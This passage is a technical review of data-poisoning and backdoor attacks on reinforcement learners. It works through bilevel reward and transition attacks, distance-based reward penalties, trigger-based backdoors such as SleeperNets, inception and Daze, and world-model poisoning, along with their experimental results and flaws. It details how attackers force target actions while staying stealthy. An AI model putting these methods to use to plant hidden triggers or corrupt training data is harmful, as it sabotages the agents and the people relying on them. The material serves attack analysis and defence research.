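The reward update moves r̄(s, a) towards the reward that satisfies the Bellman equation for the current Q̄ and the recorded next state.

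The Q-value update changes two entries. The first, for the action just taken, falls if r̄ is above the true reward and rises if r̄ is below it, which limits the distortion. Where the gap is smaller than ε, the penalty also lowers a rival action's entry, or raises the target action's, by an amount proportional to ρ and to the shortfall. The second entry is the target action's value in the next state. It rises if the attacker is currently adding reward to the action that led there, because a more valuable next state makes some of the added reward unnecessary. Calculating this effect exactly would require knowing every action that can lead to a given state. The attacker instead estimates it by adjusting the next state's entry whenever a record ends there.

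The transition update compares the value of the observed next state with the average value of all reachable next states. If swapping the next state would let the attacker bring r̄ closer to the true reward, δ increases. The weight w pulls δ back towards 0.

In the two-state example, the attacker wants the learner to move in both states. With ε = 1, ρ = 1, a step size of 0.5 for rewards and 0.1 for Q-values, and one record per state-action pair in each round, the first two updates can be worked out by hand. If the learner always moves from the next step on, the true rewards give moving a value of 0 and staying a value of 1. Q̄ starts at these values, so the shortfall is 2. In the first round, the rewards are still true and only the penalty acts, raising Q̄ for moving to 0.2 and lowering it for staying to 0.8. In the second round, the reward for staying that fits these values is 0.8 − 0.9 ×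 0.2 = 0.62. The stored reward moves halfway there, from 1 to 0.81, while the reward for moving rises from 0 to only 0.01. From then on, the rewards differ from the true ones, and the cost of changing them starts to counteract the penalty.

### The maze

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a small maze with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent loses 1 point for each move, loses 5 for grey cells, and earns 10 for moving down into the destination. Whatever action it chooses, it stays where it is with probability 0.7. Without an attack, a Q-learner goes right at cell (1, 1), but the attacker wants it to go down, on a route through the grey cells. They set the margin to 1.0 and the weight w to 2.

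In five runs, the learner came to prefer going down at the decisive cell by an average of 1.0, exactly the margin ε, and its Q-values converged to those in the attacker's table. The attacker had raised the reward for going down and lowered the reward for going right. A gap no wider than ε suggests that the attacker did not change the rewards more than necessary at this cell. But Li and colleagues do not compare the total cost with the white-box minimum.

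With a larger w, the attacker swapped fewer next states and changed the rewards more. The maze's rules limit what swapping can do. An action normally succeeds with probability 0.3, and the only reachable next states are the neighbouring cell and the current one. Swapping therefore moves the chance of success towards 0.5, so it can make going down more reliable but cannot make going right less reliable.

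To see the trade-off in numbers, suppose the attacker has to raise the Q-value of going down by 1, and the cell below is worth 5 more than the current one. If it swapped every time, it would gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9. Holding the values of the two cells fixed, the cheapest combinations are:

| Weight w | Swapping probability δ | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
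| 10 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The experiment gave the attacker unusually good data, with one record for each state and action at every iteration. An ordinary online learner rarely tries other actions once it has adopted the target policy, so the attacker's entries for those actions would hardly change. The attacker could also have avoided the double-sampling problem more simply, since two successive records for the same state and action are independent samples, and counting next states would soon have given good estimates of the transition probabilities. The maze therefore shows that the bilevel method works, but not that it was needed. The method would matter more in environments too large for the same state and action to come up often.

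Even with complete data, changing a record's next state can create an inconsistency. When a learner moves through an environment, each record starts in the state where the last one ended, so a swapped next state no longer matches the start of the following record unless the attacker falsifies that too. Li and colleagues present small changes and reachable next states as ways to stay unnoticed, but they did not test the attack against a detector.

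Li and colleagues took up the missing proof of convergence again in a 2025 journal article, *Online Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantee*. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists that article among attacks on rewards, not among those that alter transitions, so the article's guarantee probably does not cover swapped next states.

### Charging the learner for distance

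Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the optimisation problem altogether. Their attack, which they first circulated in 2023, subtracts a charge from the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy:

poisoned reward = true reward − Δ · d(a, π†(s)).

Here d is the distance between the action taken and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the largest change allowed at any step. If the actions are separate options, such as "left" and "right", d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. If they are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the penalty shrinks as the learner's action gets closer to the target, so the learner can detect which direction to adjust.

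The attacker can compute the penalty from just the state, the action and the target policy. It doesn't have to estimate next states or Q-values, which avoids the double-sampling problem. Its only choice is the size of Δ, which it has to guess if it doesn't know the rewards. The penalty makes the target policy optimal only if every other policy loses more in penalties than it gains in true reward. In the two-state example, a learner that always stays earns 10 more than one that always moves, and its discounted penalties total 10Δ, so Δ must be greater than 1.

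Among attacks that change each reward by at most Δ times the distance, this one creates the largest gap in value between the target policy and every other policy. Usually, the attacker instead fixes the gap and minimises the change.

The guarantee depends on Xu and Singh's assumption that an efficient learning algorithm mostly takes optimal or near-optimal actions during training. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − p, the average distance from the optimal action in the poisoned environment is at most η. If Δ is large enough to make the target policy optimal there, the expected average distance from the target policy is at most η + p. The attacker's expected total change over T steps is then at most Δ · (η + p) · T. For fixed η and p, this bound grows in proportion to T, so it is weaker than the sublinear bounds for low-regret learners. For deep learners, nobody can calculate η in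 advance, so Xu and Singh assume that the learner can cope with the poisoned environment.

They tested this assumption on standard control tasks with several deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The target policies were randomly generated ("random") or saved at different stages of ordinary training ("medium" and "expert"). The distances below are averages over all of training, including early on, when the learner is still exploring.

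| Task and target policy | Δ | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole, expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Walker2D, medium | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The attack on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, was almost completely successful and needed little tampering. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the learner was still some distance from the target for much of its training. When Δ was very small, this distance was about the same in some tests as with no attack, presumably because the target policy was no longer optimal.

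Other tests limited the total change the attack could make. The attack then had to stop partway through training, but the learner drifted back only slowly because it rarely tried the actions it had learned to avoid. A variant that also added Δ to the target action's reward did worse. It changed the reward at every step and so reached the limit early, after which the learner learned the true rewards for the actions it was taking most.

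The penalty also takes little compute. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* formulates a new bilevel problem at each training iteration, limiting how many iterations the attacker may poison and how much it may change in each. On a simulated swimmer, the distance-based attack was about as effective as that paper's attack and ran about 50 times faster, although the comparison covered only target policies that always take the same action.

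Li and colleagues describe both the distance-based attack and U2 as heuristic. This is fair to the distance-based attack in one respect, since it uses the same Δ in every state, even where a much smaller penalty would be enough. But their own attack came with no guarantee either, whereas U2 gets close to the white-box optimum.

### With neural networks instead of tables

Three of the same researchers later combined the two approaches in one experiment. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the margin, the squared hinge and the bilevel form, but its attack changes only rewards and uses two neural networks instead of tables. One network outputs the reward change for any state and action, and the other outputs the Q-values the attacker wants.

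Their target policy is a backdoor that behaves normally except when a chosen trigger appears in the learner's observations. It then takes an action meant to make the learner fail. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the trigger is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. The table gives the percentage of the normal return that the poisoned learner lost, with and without the trigger, averaged over five runs.

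| Margin ε | CartPole: trigger | CartPole: none | Hopper: trigger | Hopper: none | Walker2D: trigger | Walker2D: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 2 | 72 | 23 | 64 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 3 | 68 | 23 | 61 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 2 | 85 | 7 | 71 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 2 | 82 | 2 | 85 | 26 |
| 2 | 34 | 1 | 86 | 6 | 84 | 21 |
| 4 | 71 | 1 | 79 | 19 | 89 | 24 |

In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, a larger margin makes the backdoor steadily more effective, perhaps because the networks' errors outweigh a small margin. The two robots, Hopper and Walker2D, show no such regular pattern. The paper's abstract reports a loss without the trigger of 2 per cent for Hopper and 5 per cent for Walker2D, but these figures come from different margins, ε = 0.5 for Hopper and ε = 0.25 for Walker2D. At ε = 0.5, Walker2D loses 26 per cent without the trigger. An attacker would have to find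 the right margin for each task by trial and error.

The experiments also provide little evidence about growing coefficients. Zhang, Lu and colleagues write that ρ should increase during training, but they report a single value of 20. Their attacker knows more about the environment than the term "black-box" suggests. It first trains a normal policy of its own, which requires access to the environment or a good copy of it. It also needs access to the learner's stored experience, which the paper lists as a limitation.

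For comparison, they attacked CartPole with a fixed charge for non-target actions in the triggered states. Because CartPole has only two actions, this is the same as Xu and Singh's charge, restricted to those states. The two attacks worked equally well. With the trigger, the learner scored 8 points under the bilevel attack and 9 under the fixed charge. Without the trigger, it scored 497 under both. The triggered scores are hard to reconcile with the table above, where CartPole's triggered return never fell below 136 points. In the triggered states, the bilevel attack changed the rewards by 1.64 on the paper's measure, against 4.00 for the fixed charge. Over all states the difference was much smaller, 1.58 against 1.75, because the bilevel attack also changes rewards in many states without the trigger.

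The measure samples states uniformly, regardless of how often the learner visits them. This favours the bilevel attack, which may also alter the rewards of target actions. Over a long training run, the fixed penalty could change rewards less in total, because it applies only when the learner deviates from the target actions.

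## Can the learner's own optimality be written as a value-gap penalty?

It can, and this helps when there are too many states to list a margin for each. A robot's state may consist of dozens of measurements or a camera image, and its policy is usually a neural network. Some researchers therefore compare whole policies instead of actions. They require the learner's policy to be nearly the best one in the altered environment:

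best achievable value − value of the learner's policy ≤ δ.

This is a single inequality regardless of the number of states. The left-hand side is never negative and is zero only for an optimal policy. Unlike the margin, it involves no target action. Both of its values come from the altered environment, so it also differs from true performance loss.

### The value penalty

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) studies a leader who sets some feature of a Markov decision process, such as its rewards, and a follower who learns an optimal policy for it. Its applications are learning from human feedback, incentive design, and games in which one player anticipates the other's response. None of them is an attack, but the incentive design problem is formally the same as reward poisoning with a cap on each change. In it, a designer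 may add up to 0.2 to each reward of two competing players so that they behave as the designer wants.

The leader chooses the changes x and the follower's policy π together, so as to minimise

f(x, π) + ρ · [max V(π′) − V(π)].

Here f is the leader's loss, V is the value in the altered environment, and the maximum is over all policies π′. For an attacker, f could be the attack cost plus a penalty for departing from the target policy. Shen and colleagues call the bracketed term the value penalty.

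A penalty coefficient ρ of order 1/δ is enough to reduce the gap to at most δ. Suppose f varies by at most C. The leader can always pick a policy that is optimal for its chosen x, which makes the penalty zero, so the penalty at the minimum cannot exceed C. The gap is therefore at most C/ρ, which equals δ when ρ = C/δ.

In the two-state example, suppose the attacker again raises each reward for moving to x and lowers each reward for staying to 1 − x. Always staying is then worth 10(1 − x) and always moving is worth 10x. The gap is 10(1 − 2x) until x reaches 0.5, and zero from then on. If the attacker's loss is half the sum of the squared changes, or 2x², the argument above gives ρ = 5 for getting the gap below 0.1. But ρ = 0.1 is enough to close the gap completely, because the gap falls linearly and has a kink where it reaches zero, like the absolute-value penalty.

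### Why not differentiate the learner's policy?

A more direct method treats the learner's best policy as a function of x and differentiates it, which gives an implicit gradient. If the learner is minimising a strongly convex loss, its best policy is unique and changes smoothly with x, and the attacker can calculate the derivative by inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Maximising expected discounted reward is not a strongly convex problem, so several policies may be equally good and the matrix may have no inverse.

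In the two-state example, the best policy is always to stay when x is below 0.5 and always to move when x is above it. The derivative of the best policy is therefore zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it does not exist. An attacker starting from the true rewards could not tell from this derivative which way to change them. The value gap of the target policy, in contrast, shrinks by 0.2 each time x rises by 0.01.

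The leader can calculate the slope of the value gap without differentiating the best policy. A small change in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value, so the leader can hold that policy fixed. When the leader changes the reward for one state-action pair, the slope is the best policy's discounted visits to that pair minus those of the learner's policy.

Implicit gradients are well defined for some reinforcement learners, although Shen and colleagues say they are not. Many learners receive a bonus, weighted by τ, for keeping their choices random. Under some further conditions, Shen and colleagues themselves prove that such a learner has a single best policy, which changes at a rate of at most a constant divided by τ. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) also describes newer implicit-gradient methods that don't require convexity.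 Implicit gradients can still be tiny. In the two-state example with an entropy bonus and τ = 0.1, the probability of moving rises at a rate of only 0.0009 per unit of x at the true rewards, compared with 5 at the tie.

### The Bellman penalty

Shen and colleagues' second penalty uses the optimal Q-values of the altered environment. In each state, it averages these Q-values using the learner's action probabilities, adds the randomness bonus, and measures how far the result falls short of the best possible one. It then averages the shortfalls over the starting states.

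The value gap measures the loss from mistakes over the whole future, while the Bellman gap measures only the loss from a mistake at the first step, assuming optimal play afterwards. In the poisoned two-state example with a margin of 1, a learner that stays 1 per cent of the time has a Bellman gap of 0.01 and a value gap of 0.1, ignoring the bonus. The same δ therefore sets a different limit on the learner's mistakes under each penalty.

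The Bellman penalty needs a coefficient of only L/√(τδ), where L is the fastest rate at which f can change with the policy. The bonus makes the penalty grow with at least the square of the distance from the optimal policy, while the leader's benefit from a deviation grows in proportion to that distance. With L = τ = C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 10 for the Bellman penalty and 100 for the value penalty. Shen and colleagues show that the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient, so a larger coefficient means more computing time.

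The saving depends on the learner's randomness, but that randomness also makes the target policy harder to enforce. With an entropy bonus at τ = 0.5 and a margin of 1, even an optimal learner takes the target action only 88 per cent of the time, and this falls to 55 per cent at a margin of 0.1.

Shen and colleagues used fixed coefficients of 2 for the value penalty and 7 for the Bellman penalty in experiments on ten random games with 100 states. The follower's value gap still shrank to about zero, and the leader earned more than when both players pursued only their own rewards. For Atari games with simulated human feedback, they put a weight of 0.001 on the leader's loss and lowered it every 3,000 steps, which amounts to raising ρ. They report that learning was very sensitive to this weight.

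### A near-optimal learner can miss the target

In the example with the value penalty, the attack stops at the tie, x = 0.5. This counts as a success in the optimisation, where the attacker chooses among the learner's best policies, but a real learner could just as well stay. The attacker therefore still has to add a margin.

Even with a margin ε, a learner that is only nearly optimal may depart from the target policy. If it stays with probability p at each step, it loses ε each time, so its value gap is 10pε. A tolerance of δ = 0.1 then permits the following:

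| Margin ε | Highest probability of staying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

In the last row, a learner that never takes the target action still satisfies the constraint. The tolerance must therefore be small relative to the margin, and even smaller for states that the learner rarely visits, as with margins on policy scores. At ε = 1, a learner that spends 1 per cent of its discounted time in some state and always chooses the wrong action there loses 0.1, which a tolerance of 0.1 allows. For example, such a constraint would barely protect a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears.

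If a learner does not randomise and starts in every state with probability at least m, it takes the target action everywhere when δ is less than mε. A wrong choice in any state reduces the return by at least ε whenever the learner starts there, and later choices cannot recover the loss. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and a margin ε of 0.1, this condition requires δ to be below 0.0001.

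### BOME: a coefficient that adjusts itself

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, use the same kind of gap for bilevel problems in general. They estimate the follower's best result by taking a few gradient steps from its current position, ten by default, and treat the difference as the gap q. Each update then moves the leader's and follower's variables along the slope of f + ρq, with a coefficient recalculated every time:

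ρ = max(η − ⟨∇f, ∇q⟩ / ‖∇q‖², 0).

Here ∇f and ∇q are the gradients of the leader's loss f and the gap q, ⟨∇f, ∇q⟩ is their inner product, and η is 0.5 by default. The coefficient is the smallest that makes the gap shrink at the required rate, so it is zero if reducing f already shrinks the gap fast enough.

A small example shows how the penalty coefficient grows as the gap shrinks. A follower picks a number θ and loses ½(θ − v)², so its best choice is to match the leader's number v. The leader loses ½(θ − 1)² + ½v², so it would like θ to be 1 and v to be 0. When the follower plays its best choice, the leader's optimum is θ = v = 0.5. Reaching θ = 0.55 and v = 0.45, where the gap is 0.005, takes a coefficient of about 5. Reaching θ = 0.505 and v = 0.495, where the gap is 0.00005, takes a coefficient of about 50. A gap 100 times smaller therefore takes a coefficient about ten times larger,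 the same 1/√δ pattern as the Bellman penalty.

The penalty coefficient grows without limit because a smooth gap, like the squared hinge, has zero gradient where it reaches zero. The usual optimality conditions with a fixed multiplier therefore fail.

Ye and colleagues prove convergence if the follower's slope is small only near its optimum, which is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They also prove a version for followers with several local optima, which requires the condition around each one. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can violate the condition even with smooth policies, because the slope may be zero at a suboptimal policy. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that gradient estimates in this setting are biased, whereas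 standard analyses assume they are unbiased.

In work since 2024, Gaur and colleagues prove that, for learners with continuous states and a finite set of actions, halving their error measure takes about four times as many samples, down from eight times under the best earlier bound they compare. Their result requires the learner to be regularised towards a fixed reference policy, and the leader may change rewards but not transitions.

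### Poisoning a world model

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies BOME to an attack on transitions. The victim is an agent with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent simulates many sequences of actions in this model and carries out the first action of the best sequence. The attacker may change the recorded next state in up to 10 per cent of the 5,000 transitions used to fine-tune the model. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's parameters and training loss.

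The attack is non-targeted and minimises the sum of the agent's return in the true environment and a weighted measure of the altered model's prediction error. Optimising the data directly would require fine-tuning the model again for each candidate change, so Hu and colleagues split the problem into two parts.

The first stage searches for a harmful world model close to the true dynamics and adjusts a policy along with it. The policy's value gap, measured inside that model, must be zero. The policy moves towards behaviour that earns little in the true environment, while the model changes so that this behaviour looks optimal. Hu and colleagues estimate the gap by comparing the policy with one improved by 30 gradient steps. They also derive the gradient of the return with respect to the model, which weights each predicted transition by its reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

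The second stage selects the records that disagree most with the harmful model and changes their next states so that ordinary fine-tuning pushes the victim's model towards the harmful one. Another term keeps the changes about as large as the model's normal prediction errors, which makes them harder to detect.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on an agent called TD-MPC2 in 12 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average return on six of them. "Random" uses the same second stage with a randomly distorted model as its goal, and "model replaced" installs the harmful model directly, which the attacker could not do in practice.

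| Task | Clean | Random | Poisoned data | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |

Across the 12 tasks, poisoned data lowered the return moderately, by 4 to 25 per cent. Random distortion did more damage than poisoning on two tasks, including pushing. The first stage often finds a very harmful model, but altering a small share of the records cannot always reproduce it. In one test on the walking humanoid, with 30 per cent of the records altered, fine-tuning reduced the distance to the harmful model only from 0.15 to 0.11.

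The settings used for the table favour small changes. In separate runs on the walking humanoid with a looser limit, the return fell from 866 to 844 with 1 per cent of the records altered, to 521 with 10 per cent and to 242 with 30 per cent. The standard deviation between episodes was about 300 at both 10 and 30 per cent. On a second type of world model, DINO-WM, altering 15 per cent of the records cut the success rate on a pushing task from 92 to 77 per cent.

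Thirty gradient steps may not be enough to find the best policy in the altered model. The estimated gap is then too small, and the agent may find a better policy than the one the attacker prepared for. This matters less when the attacker only wants a low return, since many policies would produce one. Forcing a particular policy would be harder. Hu and colleagues point out that there may be no world model near the true dynamics that makes a given bad policy optimal. Similarly, Rakhsha and colleagues found no transition-only attack on their four-state chain once the margin was too large.

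## Can the policy be forced and still perform close to the optimum?

A forced policy can perform well after the attack only if it is near-optimal in the true environment. Poisoning distorts the learner's estimate of a policy's value without affecting the return that policy gets once the rewards and transitions are back to normal. An attacker who wants the learner to keep performing well could, for example, choose a target policy that takes a harmful action only in states that rarely occur.

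### What the learner expects and what it earns

The apparent value of the learner's policy is the value the learner estimates from the poisoned rewards. The true value is the same policy's value in the unaltered environment. In the two-state example with a margin of 1, the apparent value is 10 and the true value is 0.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* illustrates the difference with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. Someone adds a second piece of cheese during training and removes it afterwards, but the mouse still runs to where the false cheese was.

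The difference between apparent and true value is not the same as true performance loss. It compares one policy in two environments, whereas true performance loss compares two policies in one environment. *Approximate Planning*, a set of course notes, keeps separate formulas for these two comparisons. Three of the earlier attacks on the two-state example show that they can come apart:

| Poisoned reward for moving | Poisoned reward for staying | Apparent value | True value | True performance loss |
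|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the attacker does not change the rewards for the target action. The learner then predicts its own return correctly and is wrong only about the return from staying, which it no longer tries. Its loss is still 10, because all three attacks force the same policy.

### How often can a costly action be forced?

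The true loss can be worked out one action at a time. Let V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) be the optimal values in the true environment, and let

ℓ(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π†(s))

be the loss from taking the target action once in state s and acting optimally from then on. A learner that starts in s₀ and follows the target policy for one step loses ℓ(s₀). If it follows the target policy for a second step, in state s₁, it loses a further γℓ(s₁), and a third step adds γ²ℓ(s₂). *Performance Difference Lemma*, a course note, repeats this argument forever. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the result is

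true performance loss = (average of ℓ over the states visited) / (1 − γ),

where the average gives a step t steps from now the weight γᵗ. Researchers usually credit this identity to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites work by Howard from 1960. The general version in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) compares any two policies, neither of which has to be optimal.

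In the two-state example, each move loses 1, so a learner that always moves loses 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in all.

If the attacker accepts a true loss of at most 0.5, and each forced action lowers the true return by c, the learner can take the forced action on at most a 0.5 · (1 − γ)/c share of discounted steps.

| Loss per forced action | Largest share at γ = 0.9 | Largest share at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
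| 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Always moving is far outside this limit. The target policy "leave A, stay in B" just meets it if the learner is equally likely to start in either state. A learner that starts in A moves only on the first step, which makes up 10 per cent of its discounted time, and one that starts in B never moves. On average, the learner spends 5 per cent of its discounted time moving, and the loss is 0.5.

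The limit is the same whether the attacker changes the rewards, the transitions or the recorded actions.

The share is measured in discounted steps, so the limit is much looser for actions taken late. If the state included a clock, an attacker could have the learner stay for 29 steps and then move forever. This policy's discounted loss from the start is only 0.47, although it earns nothing after the 29th step. A small discounted loss therefore does not guarantee good behaviour over a long deployment.

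The loss per action, c, also includes the action's later effects on reward. Steering a vehicle off the road for one step may barely change the immediate reward but still have a large c, because no later action can undo the crash.

The formula in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* can also be used to add up the same loss along the optimal policy's path, provided the Q-values assume that the learner follows the target policy afterwards. If the target policy is "leave A, stay in B", staying in A once gains only 0.1. An optimal learner that starts in A stays there at every step, so the full loss from starting in A is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Adding up the 0.1 over the target policy's visits to A instead would give a loss of 0.1, which is ten times too small.

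### Rare, marked states

A backdoor like the one Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested can keep the loss small, because it requires the suboptimal action only where its trigger, or mark, appears. Suppose each state in the two-state example has a marked copy, and the target policy moves in the marked copies and stays in the ordinary ones. The learner then loses nothing if the mark never appears, 0.5 if it appears on 5 per cent of steps, and 10 if it is always there.

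Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, study attacks of this kind. They set the attacker two objectives:

- *Success*: maximise the probability that the learner takes the target action in a marked state, averaged over all states.
- *Stealth*: minimise the absolute difference between the poisoned policy's value and the value of a policy that the same algorithm would have learned without the attack, averaged over the ordinary states. Both values come from the true environment.

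The stealth objective compares the poisoned policy with one learned without poisoning, rather than with the best possible policy, so it differs from a limit on true performance loss. If ordinary training produces a mediocre policy, an equally mediocre poisoned policy counts as perfectly stealthy. The objective also excludes any performance the learner loses in marked states.

*SleeperNets* constructs an altered environment and proves that, in ordinary states, every policy has the same value there as in the true environment. A policy is therefore optimal in the ordinary states of one environment exactly when it is optimal in those of the other. The paper also proves that in marked states, a policy's value in the altered environment equals the probability that it takes the target action, so the best policy always takes it.

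The apparent and true values thus agree where the mark is absent and are unrelated where it is present. In the marked copy of A, moving has an apparent value of 1 and a true value of 9, while staying has an apparent value of 0 and a true value of 10.

A fixed bonus for the target action does not force the policy while keeping performance close to the optimum. Rathbun and colleagues give an example with a fast and a slow route to the same goal. The slow route passes through more states where the learner might collect the bonus for acting in a marked state, so the learner comes to prefer that route even when it is in an ordinary state and should take the fast one. Their construction cancels such side effects by making it equally valuable to arrive in a marked state or in its ordinary counterpart.

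The proofs assume that marked states never occur naturally and that each corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. Rathbun and colleagues report that the attack can still work when natural states occasionally resemble marked ones, provided this is rare during training. The altered rewards may have to be arbitrarily large, and they depend on the value of the learner's current policy in every state, which the attacker can only estimate in practice. The theorems also describe optimal policies, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not find.

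### Rewards within their natural range

Forcing an action by changing rewards can require larger rewards than the learner accepts. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) describes a task in which one action ends the episode with no reward and the other earns a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 9. If the learner accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker can make ending the episode worth at most 1, so changing rewards cannot make it the better choice.

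Their inception attack also falsifies the recorded actions, which is consistent with Rangi and colleagues' result on bounded rewards. An optimal policy in the altered environment again takes the target action in marked states and behaves optimally in ordinary ones.

The paper also claims that, starting from an ordinary state, every policy is worth at least as much in the altered environment as in the true one. This is false for a policy that acts well in ordinary states but takes a harmful action other than the target in marked ones, because it can reach marked states in the altered environment but never in the true one. The error does not affect the stealth result for optimal policies, but it invalidates the converse, that every policy optimal in the true environment's ordinary states stays optimal there after the attack.

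With rewards kept in their natural range and 0.3 per cent of training steps poisoned, the SleeperNets attack produced the target action in 56 per cent of marked states in the video game Q\*bert, 11 per cent in Pacman and none in Frogger. The inception attack reached 100 per cent in all three. On Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, the inception attack reached 62 per cent even with 10 per cent of the steps poisoned. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the design of the task can limit a backdoor. In Highway Merge, all rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot penalise other actions, and a crash ends the episode at once.

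In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls a simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. They prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in marked states and is also optimal in the true environment's ordinary states. The proof assumes that no optimal policy ever chooses actions uniformly at random. They regard this assumption as mild, since random actions are a poor way to control a robot, and argue that the result will usually still hold if the assumption fails in a few states.

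### How well the poisoned learners performed

The table gives simulation results from *SleeperNets* and from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, whose attack is called Daze. The last column is the poisoned learner's average return when the mark is absent, as a percentage of an unpoisoned learner's. In Intersection, a wheeled robot crosses the path of another, and in Waiter, a robot carries a ball to a table.

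| Attack | Task | Target action taken when marked | Return without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | Highway Merge | 100% | 99% |
| SleeperNets | Car Racing | 100% | 97% |
| SleeperNets | Safety Car | 100% | 96.5% |
| Daze | Half-Cheetah | 92% | 94% |
| Daze | Hopper | 94% | 111% |
| Daze | Frogger | 99.9% | 126% |
| Daze | Waiter | 93% | 89% |
| Daze | Intersection | 92% | 95% |
| SleeperNets, adapted | Intersection | 99.8% | 67% |

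*SleeperNets* reports a return of 100 per cent on the other three tasks, but it caps its percentages at 100 and averages each over only three training runs. The lowest figure, 96.5 per cent for Safety Car, has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with either no loss or a considerable one.

A policy also earns a good return without the mark if the attack does nothing, so returns and success rates have to be read together. In Highway Merge, an earlier attack called BadRL kept 100 per cent of the normal return but produced the target action in only 0.2 per cent of marked states.

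The last row of the table shows results for a version of SleeperNets that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues had adapted to continuous actions, such as a choice of speed. The backdoor worked almost perfectly, but the average return on the ordinary task fell from 238 to 159, despite the theorem about optimal policies. The standard deviation was 138, which suggests that some training runs failed almost completely while others were close to normal.

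Rathbun, Lin and colleagues write that Daze caused no drop in return on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and a third simulated task. Half-Cheetah's return was 6 per cent lower, though this is only about one standard deviation. Some poisoned learners did better than normal ones. On Frogger the gain was 26 per cent, which counts against the attack just as a loss would, because the stealth objective uses the absolute difference in value.

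*Beware Untrusted Simulators* overstates Daze's advantage over the inception attack in Pacman. It reports a return of 592 for Daze and 457 for the inception attack, and states that both poisoned 0.3 per cent of steps. But the original inception paper reports 457 at 0.1 per cent and 583 at 0.3 per cent, which is about the same as Daze.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor by altering the policy network after training, which falls outside poisoning as defined here. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much the alteration changes the expected discounted return on clean inputs. The smaller the alteration, the harder it is to statistically detect a change in performance.

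### A value range for the modified game

The attacker's optimisation problem can also include a constraint on value. Wu and colleagues study a two-player game whose payoffs a third party changes, and they require the value of the modified game to fall within a given range. That value is the first player's expected payoff at equilibrium in the modified game, so the range does not constrain value under the original payoffs.

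Their simplified version of two-finger Morra, an old guessing game, makes the difference visible. Each player shows one or two fingers. The first player's payoffs are:

| Fingers shown by the two players | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| One and one | 2 | 2.04 |
| One and two, or two and one | −3 | −2.86 |
| Two and two | 4 | 4 |

In both versions, each player should show one finger with probability 7/12. The original game has a value of −1/12, slightly unfair to the first player, and the modified game has a value of 0. The game becomes fair if the third party actually pays the new amounts, but if it has only misled the players about the payoffs, the first player still loses 1/12 per round on average.

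The range is an even weaker indicator of how well a player is protected. Wu and colleagues also modify a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, with fire and water as the extra actions, so that both players should choose all five with equal probability. The original and modified games both have a value of 0. But a player who uses this uniform strategy in the original game loses an average of 0.4 per round to an opponent who always plays fire. With the original game's equilibrium strategy, the player would not lose on average.

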